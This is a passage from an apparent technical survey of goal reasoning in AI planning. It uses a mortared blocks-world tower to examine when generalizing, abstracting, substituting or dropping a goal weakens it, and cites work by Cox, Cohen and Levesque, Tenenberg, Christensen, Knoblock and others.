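- on(x,y) → above(x,y)
- stable-on(x,y) → stays(x,y)
- stays(A,D) and stays(C,A) and stays(B,C) → survives-shake

Here stays(x,y) means that x would remain on y if someone shook the tower. The new goal replaces stable-on(C,A) with on(C,A) and keeps the other two joints mortared.

If the parent goal is above(C,A), the second rule derives it from on(C,A), so the entailment holds and the agent has lost nothing relevant to this parent goal.

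If the parent goal is survives-shake, the agent can no longer derive it, because it can no longer derive stays(C,A). The new goals don't entail the parent if the domain theory allows even one state in which they hold and the parent doesn't. A tower that falls apart at the dry joint is such a state.

In both cases, the agent follows the hierarchy from stable-on(C,A) to on(C,A), and the old goal entails the new one. The step preserves the purpose in one case and defeats it in the other. Any ordering defined on the two goals alone, including the class hierarchy and entailment, gives the same result both times, so it must be wrong once. Using preferences can give different results, but only because an owner who wants a firm tower ranks the outcomes differently from one who only wants C above A.

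As in the mortar example, replacing any goal g with a strictly weaker goal h defeats at least one possible purpose of g and preserves at least one other. Suppose g is the only subgoal of its parent. If the parent is g itself, the replacement breaks the entailment, because some state satisfies h but not g. If the parent is h, the entailment still holds.

When the entailment fails, the agent loses its guarantee of achieving the parent goal, but it might still achieve it. The domain theory above doesn't rule out a dry tower surviving a light shake. If the theory also contained the rule that a dry joint always gives way, an agent without mortar would know that it couldn't achieve the parent goal.

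Adding a third parent, that A stays on D in a shake, separates goals that the class hierarchy left incomparable:

| Goal | C is above A | A stays on D in a shake | The whole tower survives a shake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three joints mortared | entailed | entailed | entailed |
| Bottom joint mortared | entailed | entailed | not entailed |
| Top joint mortared | entailed | not entailed | not entailed |
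| All joints dry | entailed | not entailed | not entailed |

Cox and his colleagues' agent MIDCA ended up with the goal in the third row, with mortar in the top joint. Mortar in the bottom joint would be the better choice if the owner had, for example, screwed a cable to A and D. Neither tower achieves the last parent goal, so an owner who needs the whole tower to survive a shake gains nothing from one mortared joint and would probably prefer to be told that the mortar has run out.

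### Several parents, and contribution by degrees

A goal can have more than one parent, in which case the goals form a network rather than a tree. *Qualitative Models for Strategic Planning* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2015) uses such a network to organize the goals of a program that plays the strategy game Freeciv. If the owner wants the tower both to survive a shake and to have C above A, then stable-on(C,A) has two parents, and the agent has to test a fallback against both.

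Their goals are "type-level", meaning each applies to a whole kind of thing. "Maximize the food surplus in your cities" covers all the player's cities, including those not yet founded. A new city therefore has its goals, and their links to higher goals, from the start. Writing a separate goal for each object would be impractical, because the game's map has 4,000 tiles by default and players keep creating new cities and units.

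The program builds this network from a few starting goals and a model of which quantities in the game influence which others. For example, a civilization's population rises with the number of its cities and their growth rates, and a city's growth rate depends on its food surplus and whether it has a granary. The program can follow these links down from the goal of a larger population to an action, such as founding a city.

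KAOS's entailment test doesn't work here, because no state completes the goal "maximize the food surplus". A subgoal contributes by moving a quantity in the right direction, to varying degrees. Weakening such a goal means lowering its priority without changing its wording. For instance, building more cities and building bigger cities both help grow a civilization, but they compete for resources, and which is better changes during the game. The program represents this with numerical priorities that change with the situation.

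An agent can also relax a type-level goal for some objects and not others. Hinrichs and Forbus call this a partial trade-off and give the example of a player who builds granaries in some cities and libraries in others. A builder with the type-level goal "mortar every joint" could relax it for some joints, but would still have to know what each joint is for to choose which ones.

### Goals that carry their reasons

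A refinement network stores the reason for a goal outside the goal. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), a logical theory of intention, instead includes the reason in the goal's definition. It defines a persistent goal as one that the agent won't give up until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with only such goals is fanatical, because it keeps working on a goal even after the reason for it no longer holds.

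To avoid this, Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal relative to a condition q. Agent x has the persistent goal p relative to q when three things are true:

1. x has the goal that p will be true later.
2. x believes that p is false now.
3. Before x gives up p, x must come to believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

Let p be stable-on(C,A) and let q be "the owner wants the tower to survive a shake". If the mortar runs out, the agent may drop p because it has become impossible. But q is still true, so the agent has reason to look for another way to make the tower survive a shake. If the owner says that she only wanted C above A, the agent may drop p because q is false. It can then stack C without mortar even if it has plenty, whereas an agent without q would go on using mortar.

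The definition specifies when an agent may drop a goal but not what it should adopt next. It also allows q to be anything. A builder could have the goal stable-on(C,A) relative to "today is Tuesday", although achieving that goal has no effect on what day it is. An agent therefore also needs something like the KAOS entailment test to check whether p, or a proposed replacement for p, serves q.

Henry Richardson, a moral philosopher, worked on a related problem in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). When two moral norms conflict, people often weigh one against the other. Richardson proposes that they instead make one of the norms more specific, so that the conflict disappears. On his definition, a norm p specifies a norm q if it meets four conditions:

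1. p and q are norms of the same type (both are requirements, for example, or both are permissions).
2. Every possible instance of p would count as an instance of q, if we ignore the exceptions that most norms allow.
3. p adds substantive clauses to q, such as what people should do, when, why, by what means, or to whom.
4. None of the added clauses is irrelevant to q.

The first three conditions would let an agent specify "put C on A" as "put C on A while wearing a red hat". The fourth rules this out. Entailment can't exclude such additions, since "C is on A and B is painted red" entails "C is on A" just as "C is mortared to A" does.

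The definition has no formal test for relevance, so relevance is a matter of judgement. One more exact test, based on KAOS, is to count a clause as relevant if it helps to satisfy a parent of the original goal. If the original goal is "C is on A", a clause requiring mortar is relevant when the parent goal is for the tower to survive a shake, but irrelevant when it is only for C to be above A.

Specification makes a goal narrower, but it can help an agent that can't achieve its current goal, because that goal may be one way of specifying a broader one. Suppose the owner wanted C secured to A, and the builder specified this as "mortar C to A". When the mortar runs out, the builder can go back to the broader goal and specify it differently, for example as "nail C to A".

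Adding a clause can also make a goal easier. The weakened goal for the meeting system adds "informed in time" to the description of the people who will attend. Attending after timely notice is a way of attending, so the new goal is arguably a specification of the old one, but it is logically weaker because it applies to fewer people. An added clause makes a goal more demanding if it adds to what the agent must achieve, and less demanding if it adds to the conditions under which the agent must achieve it.

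### Putting the reason in the problem

Both devices assume that somebody has told the agent the reason for its goal. Cox (2019), in *The Problem with Problems*, argues that the standard definition of a planning problem omits this reason. A classical problem consists of an initial state, a goal, and a model of the available actions. Cox considers this a puzzle, because only the researcher, and not the agent, knows what is wrong with the initial state and why anyone would want the goal.

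He compares two blocks-world tasks. In the first, a planner has to put A on B for no particular reason. In the second, A, B and C form a house, and the planner has to put D, a pyramid-shaped block, on A as a roof to keep out the rain. The goals on(A,B) and on(D,A) have the same form. In the tree of predicates used for the tower, touching(D,A) is one step up from on(D,A), and a roof leaning against the outside wall satisfies it. An agent that knew only the goal could accept this result, since it would need to know about the rain to have grounds for rejecting it.

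Cox defines a problem as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions, and he argues that a representation of a problem must include the context that makes it one. His own representation has six parts:

(s_c, s_e, B_k, H_c, χ, g′)

These are the state the agent observes, the state it expected, its background knowledge, a history of its goals and plans, an explanation, and a new goal that would solve the problem. The explanation χ is a graph of causes that leads from the current state to the loss of choice. For the house, it would run from the missing roof through rain to damaged possessions. If the owner hasn't moved anything in and it isn't raining, the missing roof doesn't threaten anything yet.

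The history partly resolves an earlier complaint about Cox's methods, that the function β overwrites a goal when changing it. The history contains the original goal and every later version, each with the state in which it arose. An agent that had settled for a dry joint could therefore look up its original goal.

Cox's longer version, *The Problem with Problems* (2020), says that a representation "should" include the context, where the earlier version said "must". In both versions, the explanation justifies the new goal but isn't an input to β, the function that changes an old goal. So the framework can store the reason for a roof, but its formal account of goal change doesn't require the agent to consult that reason before generalizing the goal. A designer could add this requirement by making "the new goal still removes the cause in χ" a precondition of generalization.

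### Goal change as planning one level up

In Paredes and Ruml's multilevel arrangement, the parent goal belongs to the upper planner. For the tower, that planner needs two actions:

| Upper-level action | Needs | Achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Build a mortared tower | three pieces of mortar | survives-shake, above(C,A) |
| Build a dry tower | no mortar | above(C,A) |

Each action becomes a goal for a lower-level planner that moves individual blocks. If the upper goal is above(C,A) and the mortar runs out, the upper planner switches to the dry tower. If the upper goal is survives-shake, no plan includes the dry tower, and the planner reports failure unless it has some other action, such as bracing the tower. These results match those of the two-parent test, and the planner reaches them without any rule about weaker goals.

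Paredes and Ruml's experiments support a narrower point. They were responding to an earlier finding that an agent with a separate goal-reasoning module did better in a strategy game than one that only replanned. Paredes and Ruml built a small grid world with similar features. A harvester earns 50 points for each load of food it brings to its base, loses a point per move, and loses 10 whenever it is in the same place as an enemy. It doesn't know where everything is. To choose a move, their planner generates several complete versions of the world that fit what the harvester has seen, finds the best plan in each, and picks the move with the best average result.

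In one run the harvester was heading for distant food, found some closer, and took that home instead. In another it tried to reach food in a corner, found that obstacles blocked the way, and went for other food. The planner was only maximizing its reward in both runs, though observers might say that the agent had changed its goal. In the second run, no plan that aimed at the first food could improve the total once the path was blocked.

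Two of the three scenarios used a single map, and the third used ten. Paredes and Ruml didn't run the earlier agent in their world, so their results show that a planner can behave this way without a goal-reasoning module, but not which design performs better. They describe using several planners at different levels as speculation and didn't test it. They also accept that it raises the question of how to represent the upper planner's goals and domain.

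That question is hard to answer for the tower, because the table above includes the fact that mortar makes a tower survive a shake, and somebody has to supply that fact, just as a KAOS engineer has to supply the domain theory. The upper planner's own goal can also be unreachable. The planner then needs a still higher level, or a reward that covers every outcome, as the harvester has. Such a reward brings back the earlier problem of finding numbers that reflect what the owner wants.

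### Agents that don't know the parent

One objection is that agents often don't know why they have their goals. Planning problems usually list only the goal, not the reasons for it. In his preface to the papers of a 2013 workshop, Aha contrasts goal reasoning with frameworks in which people tell agents which goals to achieve and possibly how to break them into subgoals. A breakdown into subgoals describes the parts of a goal, but an agent that has to choose a fallback needs to know what larger goal the original one serves. The owner may also find her reasons hard to state, and each reason may have further reasons behind it.

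The reply is right that an agent can't apply the two-parent test without a parent, but the agent can still make some use of an ordering on goals. Suppose it is choosing between two fallbacks, h₁ and h₂, and h₁ entails h₂. Any parent that follows from h₂, alone or with other subgoals, also follows from h₁ with the same subgoals. So the stronger fallback, h₁, does at least as well by the entailment test, whatever the parent is. For example, an agent with one piece of mortar can choose a tower with a mortared joint over the dry one without knowing what the tower is for.

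This argument doesn't account for the resources the stronger goal uses, such as the last piece of mortar, which the owner may need for her chimney. It doesn't help the agent choose between fallbacks that don't entail each other, such as a firm base and a firm top. It also doesn't settle whether the agent should build anything at all, since even the strongest achievable fallback may be useless for the parent.

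The agent can fill part of this gap by asking the owner, and it doesn't need the owner's complete reasons. For example, it can ask whether the tower has to survive a shake, and the answer determines whether any of the towers will do or the agent should stop and report the shortage. KAOS engineers ask people their "why" questions before building the system, when the answers can still change the design.

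If nobody is available to answer, the agent has to infer the parent goal. Cox presents this as a challenge for future research. He wants agents to recognize a problem, explain its cause and form a goal that removes it, which he says existing systems can't fully do. Early experiments showed some benefit, but real problems were difficult to separate from minor surprises.

An agent could also list several plausible parents and test each fallback against all of them. Of the three parents in the earlier table, the tower with a mortared base secures two, including the only one that the tower with a mortared top secures. An agent that considered only those three would mortar the base without knowing which of them the owner had in mind. But suppose B might be a nesting box with eggs in it, so the agent adds "B stays on C in a shake" to the list. Then neither tower would do at least as well as the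 other on every parent, and the agent would have to judge which purpose was more likely or more important.

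## When a step up the hierarchy gives an easier goal, and when it does not

An agent that can't find out its parent goal has little information beyond the goal itself and the hierarchy above it. When it moves up from stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D), it assumes the higher goal is easier, but a class hierarchy shows only that a designer placed one predicate above another. Whether the higher goal holds in more states depends on the domain theory and the form of the goal.

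### A mortared block that isn't on anything

In the simplest form of the blocks-world actions, the mortar action adds stable-on(x,y) but not on(x,y). An agent that mortars A to D therefore achieves stable-on(A,D). If it then generalizes this goal one step up the hierarchy to on(A,D), the new goal is false and the agent can never achieve it. To stack A on D, the agent would first have to hold A, but pick-up requires A to be on the table and unstack requires on(A,D), and neither is true.

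The rule stable-on(x,y) → on(x,y) prevents this. If the designer relies on the actions to keep it true, instead of stating it in the domain theory, having the mortar action add both atoms isn't enough. In the standard blocks-world file, unstack(A,D) deletes on(A,D), but the file has no stable-on for it to delete. A robot that lifted a mortared A off D would therefore be holding A in a state where stable-on(A,D) was still true. The rule holds in every state the agent can reach if three things are true:

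- In the initial state, every stable-on atom has a matching on atom.
- Every action that adds stable-on(x,y) also adds on(x,y).
- Every action that deletes on(x,y) also deletes stable-on(x,y), or can't run while stable-on(x,y) is true.

The rule then holds at the start and no action can break it, so the designer can safely treat it as part of the domain theory.

### What a step up does to each form of goal

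Even with the right rules, a step up the hierarchy doesn't always give a weaker goal. Suppose a depot's five vehicles are three trucks and two vans, and the domain theory contains truck(x) → vehicle(x) and on(x,y) → touching(x,y).

| Form | Old goal | One step up | New goal is | State that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain atom | stable-on(A,D) | on(A,D) | weaker | A dry joint satisfies only the new goal |
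| Some | Some truck is in Paris | Some vehicle is in Paris | weaker | One van in Paris satisfies only the new goal |
| At least n | At least two trucks are in Paris | At least two vehicles are in Paris | weaker | A truck and a van satisfy only the new goal |
| Negated atom | A is not on D | A is not touching D | stronger | A beside D satisfies only the old goal |
| Every | Every truck has passed inspection | Every vehicle has passed inspection | stronger | Three inspected trucks and two uninspected vans satisfy only the old goal |
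| At most n | At most one truck is in Paris | At most one vehicle is in Paris | stronger | A truck and a van satisfy only the old goal |
| Exactly n | Exactly one truck is in Paris | Exactly one vehicle is in Paris | incomparable | A truck and a van satisfy only the old goal, and a van alone satisfies only the new one |

A step up the hierarchy weakens a goal when the predicate stands under an even number of negations (including none) and strengthens it when the number is odd. If every truck is a vehicle, replacing "x is a truck" with "x is a vehicle" gives a condition that is true of more objects. "And", "or", "some" and "every" preserve the direction of this change, while "not" reverses it.

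"Every truck has passed inspection" means that there is no truck that hasn't passed. "Truck" is under one negation, so raising it to "vehicle" makes the goal stronger. "Passed inspection" is under two, so raising it to "visited the inspector" makes the goal weaker. "Exactly one truck" means at least one and not more than one, so raising "truck" to "vehicle" weakens the first condition and strengthens the second.

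As a result, generalizing can make a goal harder to achieve. Suppose an agent has to get every truck inspected, which takes three inspections, but it has time for only two. If it then generalizes "truck" to "vehicle", it needs five inspections and is three short instead of one. To weaken this goal, the agent has to move down the hierarchy, for example to "every refrigerated truck has passed inspection".

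Cox and his colleagues' definition of generalization avoids this problem only because it covers single atoms with two arguments. Goals about every object of a type are common, though. For example, the Freeciv program has goals about all of a player's cities, and generalizing "city" to "settlement" would add to the work needed to achieve them.

Moves from a part to the whole follow no single rule, and moves along a scale depend on whether the goal sets a limit or names a value:

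| Old goal | New goal | New goal is |
|---|---|---|
| The base is painted all over | The tower is painted all over | stronger |
| The base touches the wall | The tower touches the wall | weaker |
| The base is two blocks high | The tower is two blocks high | incomparable |
| The jug holds at least 5 litres | The jug holds at least 4 litres | weaker |
| The jug holds at most 5 litres | The jug holds at most 4 litres | stronger |
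| The jug holds exactly 5 litres | The jug holds exactly 4 litres | incomparable |

Paint has to cover every part before the whole is painted, whereas one touching part is enough for the whole to touch.

The last row matters for erosion, the move down a scale. Eroding fuel(truck, full) gives fuel(truck, half), and no state satisfies both, because a truck has one fuel level at a time. If fuel is short, half a tank may be easier to reach, but a truck that is already full would have to burn half its fuel to meet the new goal. To get a true weakening, an agent should read the original goal as a threshold and lower it, which gives "half or full".

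### Raising the type of a named object

The taxonomy's example of abstraction turns "this truck is in Paris" into "some vehicle is in Paris", which both replaces a particular truck with an unspecified object and raises the type from truck to vehicle. The original goal, at(truck1, Paris), names a truck but not its type, so it has no type to raise. Adding the type and then raising it doesn't make the goal easier, because truck1 is both a truck and a vehicle in every state. The goals {truck(truck1), at(truck1, Paris)} and {vehicle(truck1), at(truck1, Paris)} therefore hold in exactly the same states.

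The type starts to matter once the agent replaces the name with a variable:

| Goal | Vehicles that could satisfy it |
|---|---|
| at(truck1, Paris) | 1 |
| truck(v) and at(v, Paris), for some v | 3 |
| vehicle(v) and at(v, Paris), for some v | 5 |

With a negated goal, the agent also has to choose how to read the variable. "Truck1 is not in Paris" could become "some truck is not in Paris", which is weaker, or "no truck is in Paris", which is stronger.

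Generalizing an object's type straight to the top of the type tree can lose too much information. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) reports an example in a search method that explores a state only if something in it is new. One version of the method forgets the type of every object it abstracts, so it checks the atom at(bob, loc) by asking whether Bob has been anywhere before and whether anything has been at loc. This often works, but it is too coarse when objects of very different types occur in the same predicate. In Spanner, a standard test domain with a man named Bob and a supply of spanners, a spanner at a location counts the same as Bob being there. Keeping the type of the forgotten object avoids this failure. Generalizing a goal can fail in the same way. For example, "something is at the gate" may already be true because of a spanner,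 even though the owner wanted a person there to open it.

The planning compiler *HyperTensioN* goes in the other direction, splitting `at` into `at-vehicle` and `at-person` and replacing the general predicate throughout the actions, the initial state and the goal. It currently splits predicates down to the leaves of the type tree, although stopping partway would be a simple extension. On a set of delivery problems, splitting alone shortened planning times, and combining it with earlier precondition tests brought every problem under 0.2 seconds.

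The split preserves the information in `at`, because at(x,p) was true in the original problem exactly when at-vehicle(x,p) or at-person(x,p) is true in the compiled one. But the compiled problem no longer contains `at`, so an agent that generalized the goal at-vehicle(truck1, Paris) to at(truck1, Paris) would have a goal that no action could achieve, like the agent with the mortared block. If the agent may need to generalize later, the designer should keep `at` as a derived predicate.

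### A weaker goal never has a dearer cheapest plan

When a step up does give a logically weaker goal, the agent gets a guarantee about cost. Let c*(s,g) be the cost of the cheapest plan that leads from state s to a state satisfying g, or ∞ if no plan does. Then

if g entails h, c*(s,h) ≤ c*(s,g).

If g has no plan, the right-hand side is ∞ and the inequality holds. Otherwise, an optimal plan for g also achieves h, so an optimal plan for h can't have a higher cost.

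A weaker goal may cost as much to reach as the stronger one. Suppose that every action costs 1 and the four blocks start on the table. The robot reaches stable-on(A,D) in two actions, by picking up A and mortaring it to D. It also needs two actions to reach the weaker goal, on(A,D). If using a piece of mortar costs a further 5, stable-on(A,D) costs 7 and on(A,D) still costs 2. If the robot's arm is broken, it can reach neither goal, so both costs are ∞.

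The guarantee applies only to least-cost plans. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds may return a longer plan for the weaker goal than for the stronger one, and may take longer to find it. A goal with a lower optimal cost also isn't necessarily weaker. "C is on the table" has cost 0 because it is already true, but stable-on(A,D) doesn't entail it. For the inspections, the step up gives a stronger goal, so the new goal's optimal cost is at least as high as the old one's. If each inspection has cost 1, the cost rises from 3 to 5.

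### Weaker at every step and still out of reach

A designer could avoid bad steps by building a hierarchy in which every step is a logical weakening by construction. Christensen (1991), in *Automatic Abstraction in Planning*, describes one that a program can generate from the actions alone. He calls the method predicate relaxation. It starts with a predicate P and repeatedly adds the states that are one action away:

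P₀ = P
Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ or "some action leads from here to Pₙ"

For on(A,D), the first relaxation is "A is on D, or the agent is holding A and D is clear". The second also includes states in which A is clear on the table, D is clear and the hand is empty. Each level entails the next, and eventually the relaxed goal may be true in every state. In Christensen's blocks world, this happens to the goal "the hand is empty" after one relaxation, because the hand is either already empty or holding a block that it can put down.

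Christensen wanted a way for a planner to decide which conditions it could leave until later. A person planning a bus trip normally thinks about the route and ignores the fare, which is sensible if they have change or there is a token booth by the stop, but a mistake if they have no money. An earlier planner, ABSTRIPS, gave each precondition a fixed level of importance, so it could not adjust to the situation. Relaxation can, because the relaxed condition Pₙ is true in a state only if some plan achieves the original condition P from there in at most n steps.

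This property makes relaxation useless to an agent looking for a fallback. If the agent could reach a state where Pₙ is true, it could go on to reach P. So if P is out of reach, every relaxation of P is out of reach too, even though it is logically weaker. In the case of the missing mortar, the first relaxation of stable-on(A,D) adds the states in which the agent holds A, D is clear and there is a piece of mortar. The agent has no mortar and can't make any, so it can't reach these states or those that later levels add.

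Going from stable-on to on helps the agent because it leads to states from which the original goal may be impossible.

### Merging two predicates

So far the goal has changed while the actions and states have stayed the same. Planning researchers also move the whole problem up a level. They replace a detailed description of the world with a simpler one, find a plan using that, and fill in the details afterwards. For the tower, the obvious simplification is to merge on and stable-on into one predicate, joined, and stop distinguishing wet joints from dry ones.

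Tenenberg (1987), in *Preserving Consistency Across Abstraction Mappings*, studied this kind of merging, in which several predicates all receive the same new name. It can turn a consistent description into a contradiction. Giunchiglia and Walsh (1993), in *The Inevitability of Inconsistent Abstract Spaces*, give his example in its barest form: if P and Q both become R, then "P(a) and not Q(a)" becomes "R(a) and not R(a)". A dry joint between A and D does exactly this:

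on(A,D) and not stable-on(A,D)
becomes
joined(A,D) and not joined(A,D).

A planner reasoning from a contradictory description could prove that every goal was already achieved, because anything follows from a contradiction. Dropping arguments can also create a contradiction. For example, removing the trucks from "truck1 is in Paris and truck2 is not" leaves "in Paris and not in Paris".

The table of goal forms shows why merging goes wrong. "A is on D" entails "A is joined to D", so moving the predicate up the hierarchy keeps that half of the description true. "A is not stably on D" is a negated atom, so moving its predicate up gives a stronger statement, which is false here.

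If a planner stores only true atoms, this contradiction doesn't arise in its states, because {on(A,D)} becomes {joined(A,D)}. It can still arise from the rules. For example, the rule that a mortared joint stays in place during a shake becomes "every joint stays in place during a shake", which conflicts with the facts if a dry joint has come apart during a shake.

Tenenberg's remedy is to discard the clauses that distinguish the merged predicates. In the theory that remains, joined(x,y) is true wherever at least one of the original predicates is. For the tower, the agent has to give up the rule about shaking but can keep the rule that a block is above whatever it is joined to, since this holds for both kinds of joint. At the level of joined, the agent can therefore still check a plan against a parent goal that C be above A, but not against the goal that the tower survive a shake, which requires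 the discarded rule.

Researchers disagreed about how much an inconsistent abstraction matters. Giunchiglia and Walsh quote Nils Nilsson, a co-inventor of STRIPS, who thought that contradictory states caused no problems, and Tenenberg, who objected that they leave nothing to constrain the choice of later actions. Giunchiglia and Walsh partly agree with Nilsson, because a planner that uses the abstract plan only as a rough guide may never use the contradiction. But an abstract proof that does use it can never lead to a real one, so the time spent on it is wasted. They also prove that for practically every kind of abstraction then in use, some consistent set of axioms has an inconsistent abstraction. No general precaution is therefore enough, and they recommend handling the problem case by case while the program runs.

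### Going up and coming back down

Besides consistency, a planner needs solutions to carry over between the levels of an abstraction. An abstraction has the upward solution property if a solution to the original problem guarantees a solution to the abstract one. It has the downward solution property if every abstract plan can be refined into at least one plan for the original problem. Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, describe the upward direction as completeness and the downward direction as soundness. Completeness means the planner misses no solutions by working at the abstract level, while soundness means it wastes no time on abstract plans that cannot be refined.

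If g entails h, every plan for g is also a plan for h, so the upward property always holds for a change of goal. The downward property holds if the agent can achieve g whenever it can achieve h. Planning researchers work hard to get this property, but an agent looking for a fallback needs it to fail, because it wants a goal it can reach when the original is impossible. Predicate relaxation has the downward property, so it can't supply such a goal.

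According to Christensen, Craig Knoblock showed that a good hierarchy can cut worst-case planning effort from exponential in the length of the plan to linear. The result assumes, among other things, that an abstract solution always has a counterpart one level down and that the gaps in it can be filled independently. Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang (1991), in *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning*, defined what it means for a detailed plan to refine an abstract one and gave a criterion for choosing useful abstractions. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, then automated the choice. His program drops some of a problem's conditions in such a way that filling in the details of an abstract plan leaves its structure intact, but this doesn't ensure that the details can be filled in. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) notes that actual planning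 domains can rarely guarantee this, and describes a planner that chooses hierarchies whose abstract plans have a high probability of being filled in successfully.

Tenenberg's own way of merging predicates in planning, in *Inheritance in Automated Planning* (1989), has a similar drawback. *Planning with Abstraction Based on Partial Predicate Mappings* says that his system has the downward property, but that its conditions on merging actions are so severe that few abstract actions may be left to plan with.

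Bäckström and Jonsson distinguish several strengths of the downward property, and the tower example shows how much they differ. Suppose mortared joints are permanent, and the abstract problem records which blocks are joined and how, but not how much mortar the agent has. The abstract state "four loose blocks" then stands for the original states in which the agent has zero, one, two or three pieces of mortar.

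| Strength | What it requires | Does the tower have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | If an abstract path exists, some original state matching its start has a path to some state matching its end | Yes: start with three pieces |
| Weak | The original path also passes through a match for each abstract state on the way | Yes: start with three pieces |
| No spurious states | From every original state matching the start, the agent can reach some match for the end | No: with one piece, it can't build the mortared tower |
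| Strong | From every original state matching the start, the agent can reach every match for the end | No: even with three pieces, it can't build the tower and have three pieces left |

A spurious state is an abstract state that seems reachable but that the agent can't reach from its actual state. For an agent with one piece of mortar, the fully mortared tower is a spurious state. The trivial and weak properties don't rule this out, because they guarantee only that an agent with enough mortar could build the tower. An agent that relied on them would adopt the original goal, fail, and have to plan again.

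Knoblock's abstraction method sometimes makes planning exponentially faster, but Bäckström and Jonsson showed that it can also produce plans exponentially longer than the best ones.

### Which details the agent can safely drop

Leaving out the mortar supply fails because an action depends on it. ABSTRIPS had the same problem when it ignored less important preconditions in its first pass. Christensen repeats an example from Tenenberg in which a robot is holding block C and block A is on block B. If the planner ignores the requirement that the hand be empty, the robot can also pick up A and hold two blocks at once, which the domain theory forbids.

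Srivastava, Russell and Pinto prove in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* that a general condition avoids this. If every action has a definite result, and the abstraction keeps every predicate that occurs in some action's precondition, then every abstract action also has a definite result, which depends only on the current abstract state.

Their counterexample is a robot that picks up blocks and puts them down elsewhere. Suppose a designer drops the predicate that records whether a block is in the gripper. Placing block b at a new location can now either move b there or leave it where it was, because the robot may not have been holding it. In reality, picking b up and then placing it always moves it, but the abstract description can't express this because the state after the pick-up doesn't record that the robot has the block. A planner that has to prepare for both results can't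 find a plan that is sure to move b.

The condition gives a practical test for the tower. With the actions in their simplest form, stable-on is the only predicate that appears in no precondition. The designer might extend the actions so that mortar also adds on(x,y) and unstack deletes both on(x,y) and stable-on(x,y), so the robot can pull a mortared joint apart. Stable-on still appears in no precondition, so an agent that has weakened its goals to on can ignore stable-on and plan in the smaller problem. But if the designer instead makes mortared joints permanent by adding "not stable-on(x,y)" to the preconditions of unstack, an agent that ignores stable-on may plan to lift a block that is stuck.

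Dropping an action's argument can be less harmful when the agent, rather than the environment, makes the choice that the argument stood for. In the example from Srivastava and colleagues, the robot can approach a block from the left or the right, and the side determines where its gripper ends up. Without that argument, placing a block again has two possible results, but the robot picks the side, so it can plan on getting whichever result it wants. Srivastava and colleagues call this angelic non-determinism, as opposed to the "demonic" kind, in which the environment picks. Similarly, in the mortar action, the agent can leave open which piece it will use, as long as it keeps track of whether there is a piece left.

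### Abstractions with a guarantee

Recent work tends to define an abstract description by translating it into the detailed one. For example, joined(A,D) is defined as "on(A,D) or stable-on(A,D)", which guarantees that joined sits properly above on and stable-on. "Not joined(A,D)" then means that neither atom is true, so a dry joint no longer produces the contradiction seen with the mortared block.

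*Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) uses translations of this kind for generalized planning, which looks for one policy that solves a family of problems. An abstract yes-or-no variable translates into a logical formula, and an abstract number into a count of objects. If the abstraction is sound, any policy that solves the abstract problem translates into one that solves the original. For the tower, the abstract problem could have a variable n for the number of pieces of mortar and an action that requires n to be above zero and lowers it. If a designer left n out, the abstract problem would allow a plan that mortars all three joints, but the translated plan would fail after the first joint.

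An abstraction can also replace the names of objects with counts. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) presents a method that builds such abstractions automatically for domains with "baggable" types, whose objects the planner can count without telling them apart. Pieces of mortar would be a natural example. The abstract problems use numerical variables that actions can raise or lower.

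*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an abstraction to be sound in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and their results. In its example, an abstract plan has to get package 123 delivered, which at the detailed level means unloaded and signed for. Each abstract action can have several detailed versions, such as different routes. If the abstraction is sound, the agent can choose a version of each action independently and still be certain that the whole plan achieves the goal. Similarly, an agent building a tower out of "joined" steps could use its one piece of mortar at any of the three joints and leave the other two dry.

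*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* states what soundness requires of the detailed theory. The theory must entail the translated effects of every abstract action and show that the agent can carry out an abstract action exactly when the abstract description allows it. These conditions must hold after every sequence of abstract actions, not just at the start. A single "mortar a joint" action would meet them at the start, with one piece on hand, but fail them immediately afterwards. According to the paper, a sound abstraction is also complete if the abstract theory determines whether each statement about the initial state is true and the detailed theory is consistent.

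Soundness can be hard to establish for a whole family of problems, so the 2026 paper on generalized planning also defines an approximate version that covers only a finite set of problems. A policy that solves the abstract problem is then guaranteed to work only for the problems in that set. If the set contained only towers with enough mortar, an abstraction without n could count as approximately sound, although it would fail for the agent with one piece.

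## Substitution and retraction: whether replacing or dropping a goal is a kind of weakening

Besides moving its goal up a hierarchy, an agent that has run out of mortar could replace the goal or drop it, changes that planning researchers call substitution and retraction. Removing the requirement for one mortared joint from the goal of building a tower clearly weakens that goal. It is harder to say whether replacing or deleting a whole goal weakens it, partly because researchers use "substitution" for changes that have little in common.

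### Replacing a goal with an equivalent

In the taxonomy of Cox and his colleagues, substitution replaces a goal with an equivalent one, so it doesn't weaken the goal. Equivalent goals hold in the same states, have the same plans and entail the same parent goals. Substitution therefore can't help an agent whose goal is unachievable, since the new goal is unachievable too.

Substituting an equivalent goal can help an agent whose planner doesn't accept the original. For example, a planner that accepts only sets of atoms can't accept the goal "no block is on D", but it can accept clear(D). The taxonomy allows semantic equivalents of this kind as well as logical ones, such as those given by De Morgan's law, but whether two goals are semantically equivalent depends on the details of the domain. In the standard blocks-world file, pick-up(D) deletes clear(D), so while the robot is holding D, no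 block is on D but clear(D) is false. This makes clear(D) the stronger goal, and an agent that replaced it with "no block is on D" would weaken its goal by accident.

### Suspending a goal while the car is on ice

*Goal Substitution in Response to Surprises* (Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues, 2013) uses "substitution" in a different sense. Its agent drives a simulated car through a grid of city streets. One control loop steers the car along its route, and another compares the car's behavior with the agent's predictions. The agent also has safety goals, such as avoiding crashes, which normally stay in the background.

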